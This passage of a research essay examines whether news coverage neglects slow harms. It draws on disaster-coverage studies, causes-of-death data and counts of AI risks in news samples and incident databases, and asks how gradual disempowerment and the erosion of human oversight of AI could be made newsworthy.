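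Eisensee and Strömberg's window closes 40 days after a disaster starts, so it could miss much of the coverage of droughts. Suppose a drought lasts a year and a network reports on it once, on a random day. That story would fall within the window only about 11% of the time. The 4% of droughts that they recorded as covered would then imply a true share of about 36%, slightly above the figure for earthquakes. If the network instead ran five stories at random times, at least one would fall within the window 45% of the time, and the true share would be about 9%.

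The first case is plausible. Eisensee and Strömberg report that 85% of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day. But coverage is unlikely to be random, and a network might well report a drought when a government first declares an emergency, which could fall inside the search window. Repeating the search over the whole length of each drought could settle the matter.

The window in Fetzer and Garg's study is even shorter. Because some disasters begin gradually, they checked their results by tracing coverage from a week before the starting date to a week after. The pattern stayed the same, but two weeks is a small part of a drought. They also measured the increase in coverage against the surrounding days, so if foreign papers were already writing about the dry weather before the official start, those articles would raise the baseline and shrink the measured increase.

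Other counts do not depend on a starting date, and most of them also show less coverage of slow harms. *Not all Natural Disasters are Covered Equal* (Mamuji and Kchouk, 2017) examined Canadian news about foreign disasters for which the government had promised to match public donations. That promise gave even slow disasters, such as famines, a date and a domestic angle to report, but sudden disasters still got more television time and print space.

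Comparisons of single disasters can exaggerate the difference in coverage. In *The disasters we talk about shape our priorities and determine our preparedness*, Ozdogan and Asgary report that the Canadian broadcaster CBC gave up to eight hours in one day to the Haiti earthquake of 2010, but typically less than two minutes a day to the Horn of Africa drought of 2011. This compares the peak day of earthquake coverage with an ordinary day of drought coverage. A fairer comparison would use the total coverage of each over a year.

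The humanitarian organization CARE (2026) avoids the problem by counting articles over a fixed period. For its latest report, a monitoring company searched for online articles published in the first nine months of 2025 about 43 crises, each affecting at least a million people. Hunger and chronic poverty dominate the list of the ten least-covered crises. In Malawi, for example, CARE counts four million people short of food.

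However, nearly half of the five million articles concerned a single armed conflict, about 20 times an even share, so a crisis that lasts for years can still get heavy coverage. A long war contains many short events, such as battles, bombings and failed negotiations, whereas hunger in Malawi may look much the same from one week to the next. This fits Galtung and Ruge's frequency factor.

### What Americans die from

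Causes of death allow a similar comparison within one country, where distance and foreign relations matter much less. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with that year's articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It covers 15 causes, which together account for 76% of those deaths.

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these 15 causes but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's share of articles was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. Coverage differed little among the three outlets despite their different politics.

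The counts cover a whole year, so the time-window objection does not apply. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025) describes other problems with the searches in a note on the method. An article counted if words associated with a cause appeared more than once, even if it was not about a death in the United States. The terrorism figure compares 16 American deaths with articles about terrorism anywhere, in the year Hamas attacked Israel. The words for homicide included "killing", "assault" and "execution", which also appear in reports about wars. Both ratios are therefore probably too high.

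The broad pattern looks more reliable than the individual ratios. Acisu repeated the count with more than 200 American news sources and found somewhat more coverage of cancer and slightly less of terrorism, but a similar distribution overall. Including articles that mentioned a cause only once did not change the results much either.

A count covering more years had the same result. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, a researcher named Isch searched 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020 for 14 causes of death. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, so terrorism got more than 11,000 times as much coverage per death.

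The categories in these numbers do not divide neatly into slow and sudden harms. Accidents are as sudden as murders, yet in the *New York Times* they received 9.7% of the coverage for 7.8% of the deaths, which is close to proportional. Murder and terrorism differ from most accidents in that somebody meant to do harm. Heart disease is slow in the sense that it develops over decades and its national toll hardly changes from day to day, but a heart attack can kill within minutes.

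Our World in Data attributes the lower coverage of slow harms mainly to their steady toll. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so an accurate headline about it would be the same every day, while each murder has a different victim and story. Readers also prefer stories like these, and editors who need readers publish them.

### Speed, pictures and place

Popular accounts of the disaster research often attribute differences in coverage to how quickly disasters unfold. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017), for example, contrasts food shortages, which develop gradually, with sudden eruptions and earthquakes. It describes a trap in which slow disasters leave the most time for prevention, but their slowness keeps them from getting the coverage that might prompt it.

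The results for individual disaster types fit this explanation only partly. A landslide is over in minutes, but the networks covered just 7% of them. After adjusting for deaths, landslides rank much closer to droughts than to earthquakes. It takes 882 landslide deaths to match one volcano death for coverage, compared with 2,395 drought deaths and 2 earthquake deaths. Cold waves are usually shorter than droughts but rank slightly below them, though the sample is small enough that this order could be chance. In Fetzer and Garg's data, floods and extreme temperatures did no better than droughts. If speed were all that mattered, landslides, floods and cold waves should have done much better.

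Pictures may account for some of this. Eruptions and wildfires are spectacular on film, even when a wildfire burns for weeks. A cold wave kills people one at a time, often indoors, and leaves little to photograph. Fetzer and Garg attribute the pattern mainly to dramatic images, although they did not measure how dramatic each disaster's images were. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the American aid agency, wrote in 1995 that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" (quoted in Eisensee and Strömberg). His remark links slowness with low visibility, and speed and visibility also go together in most of the disasters in the data.

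Coverage also depends heavily on where a disaster happens. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster in Africa needs 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage. According to the University of Zurich, a 2026 study by Kong and Purves mapped the places that British newspapers mentioned in reports on climate disasters and found that a country's wealth and trade predicted its coverage better than how often disasters struck it. Droughts and food shortages are common in poor countries, so slow disasters will look neglected in a simple comparison of disaster types partly because of where they happen.

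In the week after the 2010 earthquake, Haiti took up 41% of the news space in American newscasts, while the floods in Pakistan that year took up 3%, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation. The floods spread over weeks and left as many as 17 million people homeless. But Haiti is also far closer to the United States, and the earthquake killed many more people, so the two figures don't show how much the slower pace of the floods contributed to the gap.

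Eisensee and Strömberg's ranking is less affected by this problem, because their regression compares disasters in the same country and adjusts for the number of people killed and affected. Place therefore probably explains little of the gap they found between droughts and earthquakes. Visibility or the choice of a starting date could still explain it.

Their data also leave out the slowest harms. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1984 that the news media encourage governments to relieve famines and neglect endemic hunger, because famines are more dramatic. Eisensee and Strömberg reply that famines are among the least newsworthy natural disasters. Both claims can be true, since a famine develops faster than endemic hunger but more slowly than an earthquake. The disaster database doesn't include endemic hunger, because it records events rather than continuing conditions. Such a database would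 omit gradual disempowerment for the same reason.

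## Does AI coverage show the same gap?

Researchers could compare coverage of droughts and earthquakes with death tolls, but most AI harms have no death toll. They can still compare how often the news mentions each AI risk, though the result depends heavily on what they count. Slow harms such as job loss are among the most frequently mentioned AI risks in samples of news articles, but they are rare in databases of AI incidents, which also draw on the news.

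### A count of articles from 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched a worldwide news index for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "deepfake" and "driverless car". They found 1.2 million, of which 163,314 came from national news outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated. They managed to download the text of 42,853 of these and had the language model GPT-4o list every actual or possible harm from AI that each article mentioned. It listed 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

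The table shows what share of those 16,312 articles mentioned each kind of risk. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, unstable markets, scams, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, biased decisions, copyright violations |
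| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, extremist content |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, collapse of civilization |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining for hardware |

About half of the societal articles mentioned economic risks, mainly to jobs and financial markets. Economic risks came up in roughly 25% of all the articles, three and a half times as often as existential risks. Cognitive risks, most of which build up through daily use, came up about twice as often as existential ones. Both results suggest that slowness alone doesn't keep a risk out of the news.

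Environmental damage is also slow, but it got the least coverage, less than a tenth of what economic risks got. Allaham and colleagues call this perplexing, given how much people argue about climate policy. Since slow risks can rank near the top or at the bottom, something other than speed must explain much of the difference.

Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in all six world regions, although American outlets supplied 43% of the downloaded articles.

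These figures count mentions, so a story about something else is included even if only one sentence mentions job losses. They also leave out AI articles that mention no harm. As a share of all 42,853 articles, economic risks fall to about 10% and existential risks to about 3%.

Allaham and colleagues did not record what prompted each article. A story about a company dismissing 500 people counts as economic coverage, and so does an essay on how automation is changing the labor market over decades. The high share for economic risks could come mostly from stories about single events, as Galtung and Ruge would expect.

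The sample could also understate coverage of slow risks. Allaham and colleagues could download only 26% of the articles they wanted, mostly because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. Long articles about institutional change may be more common in newspapers that charge for access.

### What the published shares leave out

Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms into 12 broad categories but published article shares for only six. Two of the missing categories, "structure and power" and "AI governance", seem the most likely to cover gradual disempowerment and the erosion of oversight. Allaham and colleagues dropped them because GPT-4o did not recognize them well enough.

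To test GPT-4o, two of the researchers independently labeled a random sample of 1,060 mentions of harm and compared its labels with their own. They had labeled 22 mentions as structure and power. GPT-4o found 6 of those and wrongly gave the label to 8 others. Its precision, the share of its labels for the category that were right, was 0.43 (6 of 14). Its recall, the share of the category's true members that it found, was 0.27 (6 of 22), below the 0.70 the researchers required to keep a category.

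A category's true size can still be estimated from a poor classifier. Multiplying the observed share by the precision removes the false labels, and dividing by the recall adds back the cases that the model missed:

true share = observed share × precision ÷ recall

GPT-4o labeled 0.976% of all mentions as structure and power, so the corrected share is 0.976% × 0.43 ÷ 0.27, or about 1.55%. The table shows corrected shares for several categories, calculated the same way, next to the shares in the hand-labeled sample.

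| Category | GPT-4o's share of mentions | Precision | Recall | Corrected share | Hand-labeled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 31.1% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| System and operational | 14.2% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 15.6% | 12.2% |
| Cognitive | 7.0% | 0.65 | 0.77 | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| AI governance | 6.1% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Existential | 3.5% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Structure and power | 1.0% | 0.43 | 0.27 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
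| Environmental | 1.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The correction increases the structure and power category by more than half, but it is still one of the smallest, with a little over half as many mentions as existential risk. This comparison is based on only 38 mentions of existential risk and 22 of structure and power in the hand-labeled sample. If the two were equally common, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

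Allaham and colleagues measured precision and recall for individual mentions, so the formula can't correct the article shares in the first table. An article that mentions three economic harms counts as economic even if GPT-4o misses two of them. But the correction does give a rough upper limit for structure and power. The corrected count is about 740 mentions, which would be 4.5% of the 16,312 articles if each came from a different article, compared with 7.2% for existential risks before any correction.

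The category names are also misleading. "Structure and power" covers the concentration of AI and its benefits in a few companies or governments, including the effects on competition and innovation. "AI governance" covers harm from policies on AI, such as a badly written regulation. Neither category quite matches gradual disempowerment or the erosion of oversight. An article about officials who no longer check an AI system's decisions would probably go under "over-reliance", a subcategory of cognitive risks with only 10 of the 1,060 hand-labeled mentions. "Over-reliance" and "structure and power" together had 32 mentions, fewer than the 38 for existential risk.

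An article on gradual disempowerment could have gone into any of four or five categories, so this study doesn't show how often newspapers covered the topic. Its results do make frequent coverage seem unlikely.

The published shares also omit the category closest to discrete incidents, system and operational risks, which includes malfunctions, security flaws, outages and unsafe autonomous vehicles. In the hand-labeled sample, this category had 129 mentions, compared with 140 for economic risks. These counts are the study's closest comparison of incidents with slow harms, and they show no clear gap. The comparison is rough because economic risks include market crashes, and system and operational risks include social scoring, which could harm people for years.

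The labels also have some smaller problems. The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper's appendix, define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying error. The model still correctly labeled 95% of the existential mentions, presumably because the category's name was clear enough. But it correctly labeled only 5% of the 97 mentions in the sample that the researchers judged to describe no harm, so it must have put nearly all the others under some risk.

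### Six countries and another list of risks

A follow-up study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a better-tested classifier on 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used seven risk categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. On a test of 300 hand-labeled mentions, GPT-4o averaged 0.90 on a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, up from 0.60 in the 27-country study. The articles came from the same news index and the same months as in that study, so the follow-up is more a check on the method than new evidence about the news.

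The two largest categories were socioeconomic and environmental harms, most of which develop slowly, and malicious use of AI, which includes cyberattacks, disinformation and targeted manipulation.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
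| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

The slow category leads in South Africa and the United States, and malicious use leads in the other four countries, though only barely in Britain. Job displacement is no faster in Israel than in South Africa, so local politics and economics must matter at least as much as speed. Coverage also varies by outlet. In the United States, socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 40.2% of articles from center-right outlets but only 25.7% of articles from outlets on the right.

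The least-covered category was human-computer interaction, which appeared in 9.3% of the articles. It covers over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency and autonomy, so it is closer to erosion of oversight than anything in the earlier study. Left-leaning American outlets wrote, for example, about doctors who accept an AI system's output "without sufficient scrutiny". Right-leaning outlets wrote more about loneliness and the loss of human connection. Allaham and colleagues did not publish separate figures for over-reliance and loss of agency and autonomy. GPT-4o recognized this category less well than any other, though still fairly well.

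Both studies find that newspapers often mention slow harms people can picture in their own lives, such as losing a job, but mention the slow loss of human control over decisions much less.

The follow-up may overrepresent incidents, because nine of its 40 search terms came from articles about AI incidents. The effect is probably small, since the list also contained "artificial intelligence", which would catch most articles on any AI risk.

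### How the OECD turns news into incidents

Governments and researchers who want to know what AI is doing wrong often turn to incident databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are 38 mostly high-income countries, built one to inform AI policy. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works roughly as follows:

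1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that report the same happening into an "event".
2. The monitor retrieves the events that have to do with AI, about 1,000 a day.
3. Language models read a summary of each event and then its articles. They label it an incident if harm has occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, and otherwise unrelated. If the articles point in different directions, the most common label wins.
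4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles.
5. The monitor merges the event with an existing entry if the two are similar enough, or creates a new one.

The OECD's definition of an incident can cover slow harms because it includes a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event. But slow harms are hard to capture at the first step, because a trend is not a discrete event. If officials in several benefits offices gradually stopped reading their AI systems' decisions, one local paper might report on one office in March and another paper on a different office in September. The monitor might create two small entries or none, and neither entry would record the decline in checking. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

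Slow harms do get in when somebody says or does something about them on a particular day. On November 9 and 10, 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included these:

- The head of Germany's employment agency warned that AI could eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, although she expected new ones to appear in other sectors. The monitor recorded a hazard.
- The airline Qantas announced that it would cut 850 jobs in Australia, partly because of AI. The monitor recorded an incident.
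- Norway restricted new data centers because of fears about electricity supply. The monitor recorded a hazard.
- Bulgaria's ombudsman objected to a bill under which an automated system would flag disability decisions for review. She wanted people to oversee it. The monitor recorded a hazard.

The Bulgarian entry is about as close to erosion of oversight as a news event can get, and it exists because a parliament was considering a bill and an official spoke up. A scientific paper can also prompt an entry. In April the OECD added one on a Finnish study that linked prolonged use of the chatbot Replika to worsening anxiety.

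Counting entries also hides the size of a slow harm. The German forecast and the Qantas cut each count as one entry, but the forecast works out at about 146 jobs a day, equivalent to a cut the size of Qantas's roughly every six days for 15 years.

By early December 2026, the OECD had recorded about 19,660 AI incidents and hazards. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

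Boydstun's alarm mode would produce themes that come and go, but a theme's shrinking share is harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the monitor averaged more than 300 incidents a month and peaked at 435 at the start of 2026. A theme that went from 30 entries out of 300 to 35 out of 435 would have grown, but its share would have dropped from 10% to 8%. A risk that never produced an event would be absent from the monitor rather than appear as a declining theme.

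The monitor is more useful for measuring how much AI news concerns incidents at all. The OECD puts the number of new entries at 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, so only 1% to 3% of the 1,000 or so daily AI events qualify. The OECD also says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Incidents therefore can't be crowding out slow risks simply by filling the news about AI, since most of that news is about neither.

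### What the AI Incident Database contains

Members of the public submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and editors group them into numbered incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that one of the database's classification systems separates tangible from intangible harms, and harms that have occurred from those that may occur later. The database can therefore describe harms that are hard to see, but only once they have become incidents.

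Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents that the database added from February to April into 11 groups. The largest was scams that used fake video or audio, with 22 incidents, followed by political misinformation with 16. Other groups covered sexual deepfakes, fake legal citations, chatbots that encouraged self-harm and robotaxis stuck in traffic. No group covered job loss or concentrated power. Atherton describes the work as recording "discrete events via narratives" and says the result is always a fraction of what happens.

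Slow psychological harm can evidently enter the database if it ends in a crisis. One record concerns a user who spent more than 20 hours a week with a customized ChatGPT "boyfriend" and grew dependent on it. That dependence must have developed over weeks or months, but the record is dated January 15, 2025, and describes how the user grieved each time the chatbot lost its memory of their conversations. In January 2026, Time reported that incidents involving people's interactions with AI had risen in 2025, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis".

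Coverage of slow economic harm mostly doesn't show the same gap. Allaham and colleagues found socioeconomic and environmental harms in 25% to 45% of the articles they sampled from six countries. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's incidents into the same seven categories, shows no more than three such incidents in any year. That would be at most 1.3% of the 233 incidents the database recorded in 2024.

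The MIT AI Risk Repository cautions that a language model sorted the incidents and that people report them voluntarily, so the exact number is uncertain. But no plausible error rate would turn 1% into 25%. Both figures come largely from journalism, so journalists' neglect can't explain the difference. Reporters did cover economic harm, but most of it dropped out in the conversion from articles to incidents. The remaining incidents mostly involve one person harming another. The MIT AI Risk Repository counts 329 of its 426 malicious-use incidents as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

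Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, had already noted that neither database made it easy to find incidents involving labor. Ledford searched all the news reports in the AI Incident Database for seven terms and read the results, keeping only cases in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk. That left 57 incidents out of 721. Among these, the term "hiring" turned up 55 news reports, "worker death" 30, and "unemployment" 4.

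Fifty-seven is many more than the tracker's three a year would suggest, probably because the tracker files most of them under other categories. Ledford counts Amazon's recruiting tool, which ranked women lower than men, as a labor incident, but it would count as discrimination under the MIT categories. Each of these incidents involves a particular employer using a particular system. When people lose work because a whole industry needs fewer of them, there is no such employer or system to identify, and Ledford deliberately excluded harms that were still speculative.

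The OECD's monitor includes more of that speculation. Ledford found 600 American entries about workers between January 2023 and August 2024. The monitor classified 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of all its entries. Forecasts of job loss thus appear in the monitor fairly often, probably because each forecast has a publication date.

Someone who used these databases to judge which AI harms matter most would conclude that fraud is widespread and job loss almost nonexistent. Newspaper readers would get a different impression, but concentrated power and loss of human oversight are scarce in both the databases and the newspapers.

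### A study that would settle it

None of these counts was designed to compare slow risks with sudden ones. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) came closest to sorting AI coverage by time. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, they read 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onward. They define short-term risks as concrete and already present, and long-term risks as hypothetical or existential. Job displacement therefore counts as short-term even if it takes many years, while a sudden AI takeover counts as long-term.

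A better study would have experts rate a long list of AI risks by severity, likelihood, and how long each would take to unfold. The researchers would then pair each slow risk with a sudden one of similar severity and likelihood. Both risks in a pair should be present harms, or both should be hypothetical. For example, the researchers could pair doctors losing their skills with a diagnostic system failing on a single day. Because experts disagree so much about disempowerment, they should repeat the matching with the highest and lowest ratings to see whether the result holds.

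Next, researchers would count articles about each risk in a fixed set of newspapers over a full year, which avoids the short search windows that weakened the disaster studies. The set should include paywalled newspapers, which they can read through licensed archives. They should count articles mainly about a risk separately from articles that mention it in passing.

Coders would also record whether each article was prompted by an event, such as a layoff or a crash, by a study or speech, or only by a reporter's or editor's choice of subject. People should do at least part of this coding by hand. Bruinsma and colleagues tried a language model on their articles and found its judgments of risk unreliable, though newer models may do better.

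Separating the articles by occasion is what would make the result informative, as these possible outcomes show:

| All articles | Articles with no occasion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow risks get fewer | No gap | Reporters are willing to cover slow risks, but events bring more stories about sudden ones |
| Slow risks get fewer | Slow risks get fewer | Reporters or editors prefer sudden risks even when nothing has happened |
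| No gap | Slow risks get more | Reporters make up for the lack of events |
| No gap | No gap | Slow risks are not at a disadvantage |

The hardest part would be finding enough pairs. Any two risks differ in many ways besides speed, so comparing one pair would show little about slow risks in general, even with thousands of articles. Suppose coverage within a typical pair differs by a factor of four or five in either direction for reasons unrelated to speed. That seems realistic, given that economic risks got nearly 14 times the coverage of environmental ones. The researchers would then need about 40 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that slow risks get half the coverage, but only about six if they get a tenth. The MIT list has 24 detailed risk types, enough for 12 pairs at most. With those, the researchers could detect a gap as wide as the one between droughts and earthquakes, but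 they would probably miss a twofold gap without a much longer list.

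## Is slowness itself the cause?

Besides suddenness, a slow risk from AI usually lacks several things that help a story get into the news. It has no identifiable victim or culprit, there is little to photograph, researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and no organization regularly supplies reporters with stories about it. Any of these could explain thin coverage, and some are easier to change than others. For example, a government could pay someone to measure the erosion of oversight every month, even though no one can turn that erosion into a sudden event.

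### What each explanation predicts

Each of these explanations predicts something that slowness alone does not:

| What slow risks lack | What to expect if this is the reason for thin coverage |
|---|---|
| A victim or culprit | Slow harms with a known culprit get covered, and sudden harms with nobody to blame get less coverage than crimes |
| Pictures | Sudden harms that are hard to film do badly, and slow ones that film well do better |
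| An agreed measure | Coverage rises once someone starts publishing a regular figure, and it clusters around release days |
| An organization supplying stories | Coverage follows the organization's calendar and budget more closely than the harm itself |

If slowness matters by itself, a slow harm should still get less coverage than a sudden one that matches it on all four.

Our World in Data found that murders got far more coverage than accidents relative to the number of deaths they cause. Since both are sudden, speed can't explain the gap, but the presence of a culprit can. The disaster studies offer similar support for the idea that pictures attract coverage. Wildfires that burn for weeks drew more foreign coverage than storms, and American networks mostly ignored landslides.

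The other two explanations don't fit some cases well, because a slow harm can have a good measure or an organization willing to publicize it and still get little news coverage. Health officials count deaths from heart disease carefully and nobody seriously disputes the totals, yet newspapers give the subject little space. Aid organizations publicize hunger in poor countries every year, but CARE still finds those crises among the least covered.

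Slowness could also be the reason that slow risks lack culprits, pictures, measures and organizations. When a change takes 20 years, hundreds of people each contribute a little to it, and no photographer can capture it in an afternoon. Suppose slow risks get one eighth as much coverage as sudden ones, but half as much when the two are matched on those four things. Then slowness directly accounts for a factor of two, and the lack of those things accounts for a factor of four. If they are missing because the risk is slow, slowness is responsible for the whole gap, but people could still close most of it by supplying them. If they are missing for some other reason, such as nobody having paid for a survey, slowness accounts only for the factor of two.

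### Slow problems that get steady coverage

Unemployment and inflation often change slowly, yet they are among the most familiar subjects in the news. The US government normally publishes both figures monthly, on dates it announces in advance, so an editor can assign a reporter before anyone knows the result. If unemployment rose from 4% to 5% over 20 months, it would rise by an average of 0.05 percentage points a month, and a rate published to one decimal place would not change in about half of those months. Reporters would probably still cover most of the releases, because each release is an event in itself.

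People also encounter these problems directly, when they pay for groceries or a relative loses a job. Agenda-setting researchers call such issues obtrusive, and issues that people know mainly through the news unobtrusive. This distinction fits the coverage of slow AI risks fairly well. A worker who loses a job to software usually knows about it, but when an office refuses a benefit claim that no official ever read, the claimant knows only about the refusal. In the 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues, economic risks came up often and over-reliance on AI rarely. Both kinds of harm are slow, so speed can't explain the difference in coverage.

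Unemployment has a monthly figure, people experience it directly, and voters can blame the government for it, but it is harder to tell which of these advantages matters most. Heart disease also has good statistics, and most families know someone who has it, but its toll barely changes from month to month and few politicians lose an election over it. A regular figure may help mainly when it changes and readers can hold somebody responsible. If so, a monthly index of human influence might get little coverage unless it changed noticeably or a political party took it up.

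Climate change is less obtrusive than unemployment, since people experience weather rather than a change in its long-run average. But organizations supply stories about it. Governments hold a United Nations climate summit nearly every year, and campaigners time protests and reports to coincide with it. As the supply explanation predicts, newspaper coverage rose sharply around the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, although warming had not accelerated. However, heads of state also disagree in public at summits, so campaigners may account for only part of the increase, and an article about a quarrel between delegates may tell readers little about the climate.

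Slow AI risks already have some of these things. The OECD and AISI publish reports, and governments hold AI summits. But these risks mostly lack a regularly published official figure that people can connect to their own lives.

### Do people notice gradual change?

The discussion so far has been about what reporters can use. Readers might also fail to notice gradual change. If so, slowness would reduce public attention even to a risk that had someone to blame, good pictures and new figures every month.

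The most direct evidence comes from Twitter posts about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion posts that 12.8 million people sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They identified posts about weather by keyword and checked the method by hand on 6,000 posts. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that week of the year.

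Some counties had warmed since the 1980s and others had cooled, by amounts that varied with the season. This let Moore and colleagues compare how people with different recent experience responded to the same departure from the old average. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

Moore and colleagues found that people posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold, but not where the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat in humid places stopped prompting extra posts even sooner, although that estimate is less precise. The heat result was also weaker when they included drier places.

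Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, by buying warmer coats or air conditioners, by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had apparently stopped remarking on conditions that still bothered them.

Moore and colleagues infer that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier. If *T* is the temperature, the anomaly that people perceive in year *y* is:

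perceived anomaly = *T*(*y*) − [*w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)]

The weights *w* add up to 1. In the estimates, the weather of two to four years ago has the most weight. The table uses equal weights for two ways of warming by 4°C, which makes the arithmetic simpler and puts the baseline five years back on average.

| Year | Perceived anomaly if all 4°C arrives in year 1 | Perceived anomaly if 0.05°C arrives every year for 80 years |
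|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0°C | 0.05°C |
| 5 | 2.3°C | 0.21°C |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25°C |
| 80 | 0 | 0.25°C |
| Sum over all years | 20 | 20 |

The sums are equal because each is the total warming multiplied by the average age of the baseline, 4 × 5. Gradual warming produces as much surprise overall, but spreads it over so many years that none stands out. An editor who wanted at least one degree of surprise before running a story would have a story in each of the first seven years after the sudden change, but never from the gradual change.

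In this model, slowness matters by itself. Even if the place, the damage and the available pictures were identical in both columns, people would still not remark on the gradual change. Nobody has observed the sudden case, though, because no American county warmed by 4°C in a year and stayed that warm. The table also shows novelty wearing off after sudden changes, so some of the apparent neglect of slow harms may be neglect of anything that lasts.

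The results cover average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to. They also can't fully separate changes in public interest from changes in news coverage. Media organizations wrote less than 5% of a sample of the posts, but fewer news stories could still lead other people to comment less on the weather. Nobody has run a comparable study of institutions. A person who deals with a benefits office every year might get used to automated decisions as quickly as to warm winters, or might clearly remember being able to phone someone.

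The gradual disempowerment hypothesis could be true even if people notice the process. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what is happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "not necessarily", mainly because of companies' growing influence over politics and culture. If they are right, better coverage might help people see the process without giving them the power to stop it.

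### Frozen lakes and temperature curves

Presentation can make a slow change easier to notice. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of graph in experiments with nearly 800 people. Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half then saw a curve of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, while the others saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account by the research team, the two datasets had matching correlations, so neither contained a stronger trend.

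Participants rated climate change's impact on the town from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 for people who saw the lake graph and 6.6 for people who saw the temperature graph, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Liu and colleagues report a standardized difference of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the graphs made no difference. The effect on any one reader is modest, but a newspaper could produce it just by choosing a different graph. Among another 235 people, who saw data from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

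A further experiment with about 400 people tested a possible reason. Among people who saw the lake data, 73% perceived a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on when the change had happened. Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts because the underlying trend was gradual. In both groups, people who perceived a shift rated the impact higher.

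The result makes it less likely that slowness is an impossible obstacle to overcome, since the same slow trend affected one group more than the other. But the illusion may not fully explain the difference. People can picture the loss when a lake no longer freezes, whereas with a temperature curve they have to work out what the town has lost. The lake group also thought temperatures had risen more, although they had seen no temperature data, which suggests that the graph changed more than their feelings about skating. Seeing 80 years on one graph is also very different from living through them. *Informing the Boiling Frog* leaves open whether people would act differently after seeing such a graph, and none of the experiments measured what editors would print.

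Erosion of oversight could be presented in a similar way. Someone could record each year whether a benefits office had anyone who could explain a refusal without using an AI system. A map of offices that changed from yes to no would probably be easier to report than a decline in the average time officials spend on each claim. But the map could also mislead readers into thinking that oversight failed suddenly in the year an office changed, rather than eroding gradually.

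### METR's estimate of faster progress

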